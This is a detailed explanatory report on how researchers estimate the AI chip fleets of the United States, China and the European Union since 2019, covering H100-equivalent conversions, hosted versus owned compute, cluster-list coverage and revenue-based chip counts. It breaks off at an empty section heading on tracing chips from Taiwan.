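# AI computing power in the United States, China and the European Union since 2019: how national chip fleets are estimated and what they allow

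## What is counted: AI chips, clusters and national fleets

AI computing power, or "compute", is the capacity to do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised processors, called AI chips or accelerators, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. No official census records how many of them the United States, China and the European Union each have, so researchers estimate the figures from company accounts, customs records, satellite images and press reports. Many of the published estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes open data on AI. Two estimates for the same country can differ widely and both be correct, because researchers may count chips or measure their combined speed, and may include the chips located in the country or those owned by its companies.

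### From one chip to a fleet

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all modern AI, consists largely of stored numbers called weights. To process a sentence or an image, a computer converts it into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, with both arranged in large tables called matrices. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications and about as many additions. The result has a million entries, and none of them depends on any other, so a machine with thousands of arithmetic units can work on thousands of entries at once. AI chips are built to do this, and the best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series.

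To decide which chips count as AI chips, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, started from an existing catalogue of machine-learning hardware. For chips outside it, they looked for fast memory, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, support for the number formats common in AI training, and a record of having trained a notable model. Such counts usually exclude gaming cards, although some people use them for AI.

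Training is the process that sets a model's weights. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, works out how far the output was from the target, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its day, takes far too much arithmetic to train on one chip. A run that keeps 50,000 chips busy for 90 days would take a single chip more than 12,000 years. One chip also has too little memory. Just storing a trillion weights at one byte each would take 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each.

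Developers therefore split the work, giving each chip a part of the batch or a part of the model. The chips then have to combine their results, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A chip does no useful work while it waits for data, and Epoch AI notes in a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia that this overhead grows at the scale of frontier training, which needs tens of thousands of chips. Distance adds to the delay, because each chip in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack but only 100 to chips outside it.

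A cluster is a group of many AI chips on one site, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on a single job. Pilz and colleagues use the term "AI supercomputer" for much the same thing. They require a system to be on a contiguous campus and to have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it starts up. In March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power.

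A national fleet is every AI chip attributed to a country, whether or not the chips can work together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips worldwide by the end of 2025. Many of these are never used to train frontier models. They are used instead to answer users' requests, choose posts and advertisements for Meta and Google, or run scientific simulations. A country with a million chips in a thousand scattered sites would have a large fleet but no cluster fit for frontier training. Such a fleet could become usable for frontier training if developers learn to spread one run over several sites, which Pilz and colleagues think companies may do more often as single sites run short of power.

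### Speed, precision and the H100-equivalent

Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At that rate it would finish the thousand-by-thousand multiplication above in about two millionths of a second.

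The number of bits determines the precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and an 8-bit number only 256, so 8-bit calculations are rounded more coarsely, but the chip has less data to move and multiply. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, and the same H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. AI developers have found ways to work with coarser rounding, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4.

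A figure in FLOP/s is of little use without its precision. Pilz and colleagues give Colossus a speed of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision as of March 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, gives that site 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 8-bit precision as of August 2026. The second figure is four-fifths of the first, but at equal precision Horinger is about two-fifths as fast as Colossus.

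To avoid such long numbers, most recent work converts everything into H100-equivalents, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of one chip ÷ peak speed of one H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind many published comparisons, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. The speeds are "dense", meaning they exclude the higher figures chipmakers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. For a chip that cannot handle 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed.

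Converting Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, into H100e requires judgement because no 8-bit speed has been published for it. Epoch AI doubles the chip's 16-bit speed to get 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations a second. Dividing by the H100's 1,979 gives 0.76 to 0.81 H100e per chip. The lower value is close to what Epoch AI's totals imply, since it converts about 600,000 of these chips into about 460,000 H100e. Nvidia's B200 and B300 are each rated at about 2.5 H100e in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, where most of them go, and about a tenth lower when sold singly.

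| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip (dense 8-bit) | 100,000 chips in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 32,000 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 | 100,000 |
| B200, B300 | Nvidia | 2.5 | 250,000 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 | 230,000 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 | 66,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.76 | 76,000 |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | 0.5 | 50,000 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | 0.26 | 26,000 |

100,000 Ascend 910Cs amount to 76,000 H100e, and 100,000 B300s amount to 250,000. Matching the rated performance of those Nvidia chips would take about 330,000 of the Huawei ones. The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, has a lower rating than its predecessor. Huawei made it with smaller pieces of silicon, probably because its Chinese manufacturer gets more working chips from each wafer that way.

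Counting chips overstates the computing power of a country with weaker chips. Using customs data, Epoch AI found that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, as the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The average AI chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

H100e still measures only theoretical computing speed, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. Its most obvious omission is memory. Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, yet the two count the same in H100e. Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same computing silicon. One moves 1.6 terabytes a second in and out of memory, and the other moves 4, thanks to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked kind that most leading AI chips use and that China struggles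 to make. The second version will be much better for generating answers, because a model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly to produce each one.

The choice of unit can greatly change the ratio between two countries' chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 production has nearly 200 times the total arithmetic speed of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, and 71 times the memory bandwidth. The ratio also depends on numerical precision. Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at 8 bits and 6.75 times as fast at 4 bits.

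Networking and software determine how much of a machine's peak performance a real job gets. The share a training run achieves, called its utilisation, can differ greatly between machines with the same rating. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran one model-serving workload on a single type of Nvidia rack with two different software packages and got 1,920 units of text per second per chip from one and 9,228 from the other. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Reliability also matters, because one failed part can leave thousands of chips waiting for its results. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, which requires more switches and optical modules and so adds parts that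 can break.

Even for a fleet made up mostly of American designs, H100e can fail to reflect changes in what the fleet can do. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e remains the best single measure of a fleet's size, but it is much less reliable for predicting what two differently built fleets can do. It probably overstates the capacity of Chinese chips for training.

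### Hosted, owned and used compute

After converting chips into a common unit, analysts still have to decide which country each chip belongs to. A country's hosted compute includes the chips located there, its owned compute those owned by companies headquartered there, and its used compute those on which users based there run jobs. A chip usually belongs to the same country under all three definitions. For example, a chip in Iowa that Google owns and uses to train its own models is always counted as American.

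If an American cloud company owns 10,000 B300s in a data centre in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, those 25,000 H100e count towards Malaysia's total by location, the United States' by ownership and China's by use. All three counts are valid, but mixing them is a mistake. An analyst who adds the rented chips to China's total and then compares it with an American total by ownership has counted the same chips on both sides. American rules generally permit Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists, as Epoch AI explains in its work on smuggling.

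Each estimation method tends to use one of these definitions. Pilz and colleagues sort clusters by location, but warn that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) counts chips by owner, so chips that a developer rents from a cloud company are counted as the cloud company's. Its "China" category covers chips bought by companies based in mainland China. It excludes smuggled chips, which have a separate category, and chips that Chinese firms rent offshore.

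Used compute is the hardest to observe, because rental contracts are mostly private, but it can be estimated from demand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts every chip China could have obtained and separately estimates compute from what the country's models need for training and serving users. A demand-based estimate includes chips rented abroad as well as those at home.

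The best definition depends on the question. Chips should be counted by location when the question is about electricity supply or a government's power to inspect or seize them, and by use when it is about who can train a model. Ownership says little about use inside the United States, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share of the world's AI computing power owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025. Only rentals that cross a border affect national totals, since those between American firms cancel out. The totals also vary by definition when companies build abroad, as the big American ones often do. Their sites in Europe count towards both the EU's hosted compute and America's owned compute.

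The nationality of compute is separate from the nationality of the model it runs. If an American firm runs a Chinese model for its own customers, the compute it uses is still American. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread.

### Stock, flow and the export rules

The stock is the capacity installed at a given date, and the flow is what buyers add during a period. In practice, most "stock" figures are running totals of deliveries. Epoch AI adds up chips from 2022 onwards without subtracting retired ones. It counts a chip once the designer delivers it, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches it on.

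Neglecting old chips causes little error because growth has been so fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the last 12 months of deliveries would account for 60% of all computing power ever delivered, and the last 24 months for 84%. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Luke Emberson reports that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year. The two figures are compatible because Emberson's period starts in 2022 and includes the 2023 surge.

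With such growth, figures for national shares also become outdated quickly. If a country with 10% of the world's stock received only 5% of the next year's deliveries, its share of the stock would fall to 7% within that year at the same growth rate, even though it had lost no chips. A country's share of deliveries shows where its share of the stock is heading, and confusing the two can cause an error of several percentage points.

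For China, the flow depends heavily on American export controls. These restrict access by China and some other countries to advanced AI chips, the machines for making them and key components such as HBM. The US government's stated reason is national security, especially the military uses of advanced computing. Its early measures covered chipmaking equipment and specific companies, and in October 2022 it extended them to advanced AI chips in general. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that complied with the new limits, but the government banned those too in October 2023. It has changed course more than once since then, blocking a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025 and partly relaxing the rules later that year. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a policy that could move toward either bargaining with China or stricter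 enforcement.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production that 72% of the AI computing power buyers have acquired since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18% or so is spread across all other countries, including the EU members. The US lead by location was still widening in 2026, when 78% of the computing power added in the first half of the year went to the United States.

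## Counting known clusters: the 2019 to 2025 record

Estimates from customs records begin only in 2022. For earlier years, the main public record is a list of individual clusters that Pilz and colleagues compiled from news reports, company announcements and existing databases. It gives the share of computing power hosted in each country from January 2019 onwards. The researchers estimate that in March 2025 the list covered 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power. The national shares are right only if the missing clusters are spread across countries in roughly the same proportions as the known ones.

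### How the researchers built the list

The researchers started with automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", repeated for every 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025. They also searched by country and year. The searches found more than 20,000 web pages. The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to extract the name of every cluster on each page and the number and type of its chips. After removing duplicates, they had about 2,500 possible clusters, which they checked by hand.

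They added systems from other sources, including Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, a marketplace for renting chips and the Top500, a long-running ranking of supercomputers. The Top500 gives the number of processor cores, which must be divided by the number of cores per chip to get the number of chips. For example, Epoch AI's entry for the German machine Jupiter lists 3,106,752 cores in its AI chips. Each chip has 132 cores, so Jupiter has 23,536 chips.

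To be counted, a cluster needed at least 1% of the leading system's speed, a threshold that rose over time. In 2019 the leader was Summit, an American government machine with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips, so about 280 V100s were enough. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, and the threshold was 2,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) sets slightly looser rules, with a fixed threshold of 1,000 H100s for clusters built after 2024. Either approach will undercount the chips of a country that has most of them in small sites.

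The full database had 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues removed 85 that were too small and 14 for other reasons, such as having the wrong kind of chip. Of the remaining 726, 501 dated from 2019 or later, the source of the often-quoted figure of "500 AI supercomputers". For the national totals, they also removed 92 possible duplicates, 36 systems that were not clearly on one site, 15 whose existence was doubtful and 113 that were still only planned. That left 470 clusters, 389 of them from 2019 or later.

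Many clusters grow in stages. When an owner expands one by more than 20%, Epoch AI creates a new record for the enlarged version. Pilz and colleagues then exclude the old record from that date onward to avoid counting the same chips twice.

China needed a separate search, which two Chinese-speaking analysts carried out. Pilz and colleagues do not publish their method for it, because several Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had been removed or replaced with malware. For the same reason, the public dataset hides the names of Chinese systems, so outsiders cannot check any Chinese entry against its source. It also rounds their figures to one significant digit. A cluster of 15,000 H100e would appear as 20,000, which overstates it by a third.

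Chinese sources are also harder to interpret. Announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, or give a combined total for several campuses. Some give the number of server racks, which is hard to convert into a number of chips. Many state a speed without saying at what numerical precision. Announcements elsewhere do this too, but researchers can sometimes work out the precision. When the Malaysian company YTL announced a system with more than 300 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, Epoch AI compared this with Nvidia's advertised figure for one rack and concluded that YTL was using 4-bit numbers. At 8-bit precision, the planned system has about a quarter of the announced speed. Researchers can't make this kind of correction for the many Chinese announcements that don't identify a known chip to compare against.

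### Limits of the Top500

Before this dataset, studies of the world's supercomputers relied on the Top500, a ranking published since 1993. Entry is voluntary and requires the owner to run LINPACK, a program that solves a large system of linear equations, which takes the machine away from more valuable work. Cloud companies gain little from entering and often prefer to hide from competitors how many large systems they have. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid attention from the US government, which had sanctioned several Chinese supercomputing organisations.

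LINPACK is also a poor measure of AI performance because it uses 64-bit numbers. Microsoft's Eagle scored only about a quarter higher on it than Japan's Fugaku, with 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s against 4.4 × 10¹⁷. At 8-bit precision, Eagle is nearly seven times as fast as Fugaku, which has no GPUs or similar chips.

These problems have grown as companies have come to own most AI computing power. In Pilz and colleagues' list, their share rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. A national comparison based on today's Top500 would cover mostly government and university machines. It would overstate the position of countries with big public programmes, several of them in Europe, and would include almost nothing that China has built since 2022.

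### The country shares and the Chinese peak

At the start of 2019 the United States hosted about 70% of the 16-bit computing power on the list and China about 20%. China's share climbed to about 40% at the start of 2022 before falling back. In March 2025 the United States had around 75% and China around 15%, and the EU's total works out at just under 5%. These shares are based on where the computing power is located, not who owns it, but people sometimes quote them as shares of ownership. Even the summary that Pilz, Rahman and colleagues wrote for Epoch AI's website describes the United States as "owning" 75% in one passage and hosting it in another.

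Pilz and colleagues do not know whether the Chinese peak was real or an artefact of their low coverage. Much of the peak comes from one machine, Sunway OceanLight, which led the world in 2021. Its 16-bit speed of 5.95 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s was almost a third of the known Chinese total at the end of that year. The researchers hesitated to include it because its chips mainly do the work of ordinary processors. Without it, China's share at the start of 2022 would have been about 31% instead of 40%.

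To test their coverage of China, they compared their totals with estimates of all Chinese 16-bit computing power from the market-research company IDC:

| End of year | Known Chinese clusters (10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 16-bit) | IDC's total for China (10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 16-bit) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
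| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

Coverage of Chinese clusters was no better at the end of 2021 than a year earlier, so a sudden improvement in finding them did not cause the peak. The peak could still have come from missing American clusters. If the researchers had found twice as large a fraction of China's clusters as of everyone else's, a true Chinese share of 25% would have looked like 40%. They could not rule this out because they found no reliable yearly totals for other countries. Google's TPUs are a likely part of the missing American capacity, since the list includes less than 4% of them.

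China's computing power grew fast in this period, and IDC's figure doubled in 2021 alone. But the 40% share is too uncertain to support any claim that China nearly caught up with the United States and then fell behind because of export controls. China's share had also begun to fall several months before the October 2022 controls.

The same comparison also casts doubt on the recent Chinese figures. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the known Chinese clusters grew 3.5-fold, while IDC's total grew only 1.7-fold. The known clusters' share of IDC's total therefore doubled, so a factor of two in their apparent growth came from finding a larger share of the computing power that existed.

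### Two units in one comparison

Pilz and colleagues give national totals for March 2025 in H100e and in 16-bit FLOP/s. The last column here converts the 16-bit totals at the H100's own 16-bit speed:

| Hosted in | H100e as published | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100e at 16-bit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 920,000 |
| China | 110,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 190,000 |
| European Union | 50,000 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 57,000 |

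They write that the American total is almost 9 times China's and 17 times the EU's. The EU ratio matches the published H100e figures, but the American total is only 7.7 times China's by those figures and 4.8 times by the 16-bit ones. Rounding cannot explain the discrepancy, since the rounded H100e figures allow a ratio of 8.1 at most. The "almost 9" is probably a mistake, perhaps left over from an earlier version of the data.

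The gap between 7.7 and 4.8 comes from how the researchers calculated H100e. They divided each system's speed at the lowest precision its chips support, out of 32, 16 and 8 bits, by the H100's 8-bit speed. A cluster of H100s comes out the same size in either unit, but a cluster with only a 16-bit speed on record gets half as many H100e, because the calculation divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed.

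Two entries in Epoch AI's dataset show the effect. Tesla's Cortex cluster has a 16-bit speed of 4.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and counts as 50,000 H100e. An anonymous Chinese system has a slightly higher 16-bit speed, 5.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but no recorded 8-bit speed. It counts as 30,000 H100e, rounded up from about 25,000.

This treatment is reasonable for 8-bit work if the Chinese chips gain no speed from 8-bit numbers. If the owner merely didn't publish an 8-bit speed, it halves the system's counted speed without justification. Hardware details are missing much more often for Chinese systems than for American ones, so the treatment lowers China's total most. Using 16-bit precision throughout raises the Chinese total by about three-quarters and the American total by only 8%. The true ratio of American to Chinese rated speed among the known clusters probably lies between 4.8 and 7.7.

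The shares of 75% and 15% are 16-bit figures and imply a ratio of 5. They are not comparable with "almost 9 times", which uses a different unit. Figures from Epoch AI's chip sales database are not directly comparable either, because a chip without 8-bit support counts for twice as much there as in Pilz and colleagues' totals.

### From known clusters to national fleets

If the list covers 10 to 20% of what exists, the true totals are five to ten times the listed ones. On that basis, the United States hosted between 4.25 and 8.5 million H100e in March 2025, China between 550,000 and 1.1 million, and the EU between 250,000 and 500,000.

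The top of the American range is probably too high. Pilz and colleagues collected estimates of companies' total production of each main type of AI chip through the end of 2024. The highest of these add up to about 7 million H100e worldwide, excluding the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. The likely reason for the gap is that the lower estimate of coverage, about 10%, is based on the number of chips. The list includes between 20 and 37% of all H100s but hardly any TPUs, most of which were much slower than H100s, so it must cover a larger share of computing power than of chips.

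Multiplying every country's total by the same number leaves the ratios between countries unchanged, which is right only if coverage is equally good everywhere. If the researchers found 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, the ratio of American to Chinese capacity in H100e would fall from 7.7 to about 4. If the percentages were reversed, it would rise to about 15. Epoch AI's best estimate is that the data cover about 15% of the big American companies' capacity and about 20% of China's, which would raise the 16-bit ratio from 4.8 to 6.4.

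Coverage varies between companies. The list has 43% of the H100s that Meta reported, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It has about 3% of the Nvidia chips that press reports attribute to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and none of those attributed to Tencent, another large Chinese internet company. It also has about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. The figures for China are far below the list's 20% coverage of the country as a whole, partly because many Chinese entries give a total speed without naming a chip. Those entries count toward the national total but not toward totals by chip type.

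Another test compared the list with the largest known training runs. The list contains a cluster that the developer used or could plausibly have used for about half of the 25 largest runs in the world, and for about two-thirds of the largest Chinese runs. So the researchers seem to have found the clusters behind well-known Chinese models at least as reliably as those behind American ones, even though they missed most of the chips at China's biggest internet companies.

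Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so public systems are over-represented. This probably inflates the EU's share, because public supercomputers make up much of Europe's known capacity. Adding the missing clusters seems more likely to raise the American share than to lower it, because the list includes few of Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's own chips. Nobody has measured the size of that effect.

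### How much one system can change

Colossus made up more than a fifth of the American 16-bit total in March 2025. Without it, the US share would have been about 70% instead of 75%. If China had also had a cluster that size, its share would have risen to about 27%. A single cluster can change a smaller fleet's total even more. Jupiter added about 40% to the EU's March total when it started up in June 2025.

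The choice of which records to include matters just as much. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) contains monthly 16-bit totals that its staff calculated from Epoch AI's dataset. China's total at the end of 2024 is 349 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in that series, compared with 146 × 10¹⁸ in Pilz and colleagues' count. Much of the difference seems to come from three Chinese entries that add up to 130 × 10¹⁸. Pilz and colleagues left them out because Epoch AI marks them as not being single clusters, but in each month when any of them started up, the Federal Reserve series rises by at least the amount they would have added.

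In the American series, the staff appear to have made a different mistake, counting the first 100,000 chips in Colossus twice. The series rises by 100 × 10¹⁸ in September 2024, which matches the original cluster of 100,000 chips, and by 198 × 10¹⁸ in February 2025, which matches all 200,000 chips in the enlarged version.

The date of China's peak share also differs in the Federal Reserve's figures. China already had 40% of the total in January 2020, level with the United States, and reached 48% in April 2021. By January 2022, when Pilz and colleagues find the peak, its share had fallen to 37%. The later fall was partly due to a single American machine, the government supercomputer Frontier. China's share dropped from 33% to 25% in May 2022, when Frontier appears to enter the data.

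### Later versions of the dataset

Epoch AI kept adding clusters after the paper came out and renamed the collection "GPU Clusters" because many of the systems do work unrelated to AI. An update from around May 2025 uses the 417 clusters with a known country, start date and 16-bit speed. It puts the United States' share at 74.5%, China's at 14.1%, the EU's at 4.8%, Norway's at 1.8% and Japan's at 1.4%. These shares are almost the same as in March, but only two months had passed, so the similarity is little evidence that they are accurate. Epoch AI warns that any country's share could be wrong by 5 percentage points or more. An error of 5 points would put the EU's true share at about double the published figure or close to zero.

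The dataset also includes planned clusters, which some users mistakenly count as existing ones. A chart on the data-visualisation site Voronoi lists ten countries as "operating" 496 clusters equivalent to 79 million H100s. The known clusters in the United States, China and the EU totalled about 1 million H100e in March 2025. Seven planned sites in Epoch AI's data account for 63 million. One of them, a campus Meta was rumoured to be considering, is listed at 20 million H100e and labelled as unlikely to exist in that form.

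Epoch AI has since marked the dataset as deprecated. It now refers readers to a database of large data centres for individual sites and to an explorer for national shares. The explorer, which Epoch AI launched in October 2026, is based on customs records and Chinese chip production.

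## Counting from chip sales and customs records

A list of known clusters leaves out unreported ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from total supply, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and nearly all of those chips pass through factories in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates owned compute by working out how many chips each designer has sold and who bought them. It separately estimates hosted compute by using customs records to work out which country the chips went to.

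### Turning Nvidia's revenue into chips

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company. It publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI therefore works backwards from the revenue:

chips of one model = total chip revenue × that model's share of revenue ÷ its average price

The first step is to find Nvidia's "Compute" revenue, which comes mostly from chips and the servers that hold them. Its larger "Data Center" figure also includes "Networking", which covers cables and switches. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Compute revenue was $102.3 billion and Data Center revenue was $115.3 billion, so an analyst who used the Data Center figure would overstate the number of chips by 13%. Epoch AI also subtracts 1 to 5% for software and cloud services.

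Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its revenue by model, but its executives' comments to investors give a good idea of the mix. In that fiscal year, about 13% came from the H20, the weaker chip for China. In the last quarter, $11 billion came from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. Nearly all the rest came from Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. A simplified version of the calculation, which treats 97% of Compute revenue as hardware and takes the middle of each of Epoch AI's price ranges, looks like this:

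| Model | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.16 million |
| B200 | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 0.74 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.03 million | 3.57 million |

The H20 accounted for 13% of the revenue but only about 4% of the computing power, because its peak 8-bit speed is 15% of an H100's. The count of about a million H20s agrees with the figure analysts gave Reuters for 2024.

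The estimate depends heavily on chip prices, which Nvidia doesn't publish. Epoch AI puts the price of a Hopper chip in 2024 at $25,000 to $32,000. The low price implies sales of 3.0 million Hoppers that year, and the high price 2.35 million. The estimate also depends on how revenue is divided between chip types. If $10 billion of the revenue attributed to Hopper had come from Blackwell, the total would lose 355,000 H100e from Hopper and gain about 670,000 from Blackwell, because Blackwell chips give more computing power per dollar.

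Nvidia has provided one good check on these estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells outside China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total in H100e is about 7% below Nvidia's, which is close for a figure built from press reports of prices.

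The disclosure still left the price per chip uncertain. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, while Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's accounts gives about $126 billion, or roughly $30,000 per chip. Rounding and sales of whole servers could each explain part of the difference.

Epoch AI uses the same approach for AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling AI chips to other companies. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes another check for the whole database, which compares the amount of memory, packaging and silicon the estimated chips would have needed with industry estimates of how much suppliers produced.

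### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google doesn't say how many TPUs it has, but it buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that handles part of the design and orders the manufacturing. Broadcom had $12.2 billion in AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. About 65 to 70% of that, or $8 to 8.5 billion, came from custom AI chips and the rest from networking. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is around $12 billion.

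Epoch AI estimates the price per chip by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and dividing by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make, so at a 60% margin Google would pay about $12,500. Epoch AI's median estimate is $12,000. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, the same spending would have bought 50% more v7s.

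The mix of models affects the estimate even more than it does for Nvidia, since $12 billion would buy 1 million TPU v7s or 2.9 million of the cheaper v6e. Epoch AI estimates the mix from launch dates and conversations with experts, who say that Google's suppliers usually switch quickly from one model to the next. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Shipments rose about 65% from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because production had shifted to faster models.

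Estimates can be far off when there is no revenue figure to start from. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, relying mainly on evidence from two large data centres and guesses about their share of the total. A month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure, an error of about 700,000 H100e, while most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's database extend only about a factor of 1.5 either way. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number but is still more confident in its estimates for Nvidia than in those for Amazon.

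For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates of how many Ascend chips the company shipped. These roughly agree for 2024, when most analysts estimated 400,000 to 450,000 of the older 910B, but they diverge for 2025. SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the newer 910C and 152,000 of the 910B, the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 Ascends in total, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China. At 0.76 H100e per chip, the 910C estimates range from about 230,000 to 500,000 H100e. The uncertainty about Huawei alone is a large fraction of China's domestic supply, but only 1 or 2% of the world's computing power.

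### From sales to owners

To work out who bought the chips, Epoch AI uses chipmakers' and buyers' financial reports, capital spending, analysts' estimates and data on large data centres. Some chips are easy to assign. Nearly all TPUs counted through 2025 belong to Google, and Chinese companies bought the vast majority of the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with export controls. Standard Nvidia chips are harder to assign because dozens of companies buy them and few report how many.

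Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google owned the most, with holdings that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of these. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled or rented chips. That was less than any one of the biggest American companies owned, and the Chinese share had fallen over time.

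Epoch AI's ranges for two companies can overlap even when one almost certainly owns more chips than the other, as its *AI Chip Owners* explains. This is because the estimates can be wrong in the same direction. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, the estimates for Microsoft and Meta are both too low.

The 71% counts only some of the American companies that own computing power. It leaves out all the others, including CoreWeave, a cloud company, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's clusters. Chinese companies have about 5% of the world's computing power, and about 24% belongs to all other owners, American or not, so American companies own between 71% and about 95%. The 71% is sometimes taken for the American share, but it also doesn't measure how much computing power is located in the United States.

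The share located in the United States could be higher or lower than 71%, because American cloud companies often build data centres abroad and other owners also have sites in the United States. If the five companies kept a fifth of their computing power abroad, their American sites would hold 57% of the world total, before counting other owners' sites. The five also don't own all the chips they use, since Meta rents some from Google and CoreWeave.

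Some delivered chips are not running yet, partly because the first buyer may be a company that assembles servers. If chips take three months after delivery to start running and the total is growing 3.3-fold a year, the number delivered is about a third larger than the number running. The delay has little effect on national shares unless some countries take much longer than others to install their chips.

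### Following chips from Taiwan

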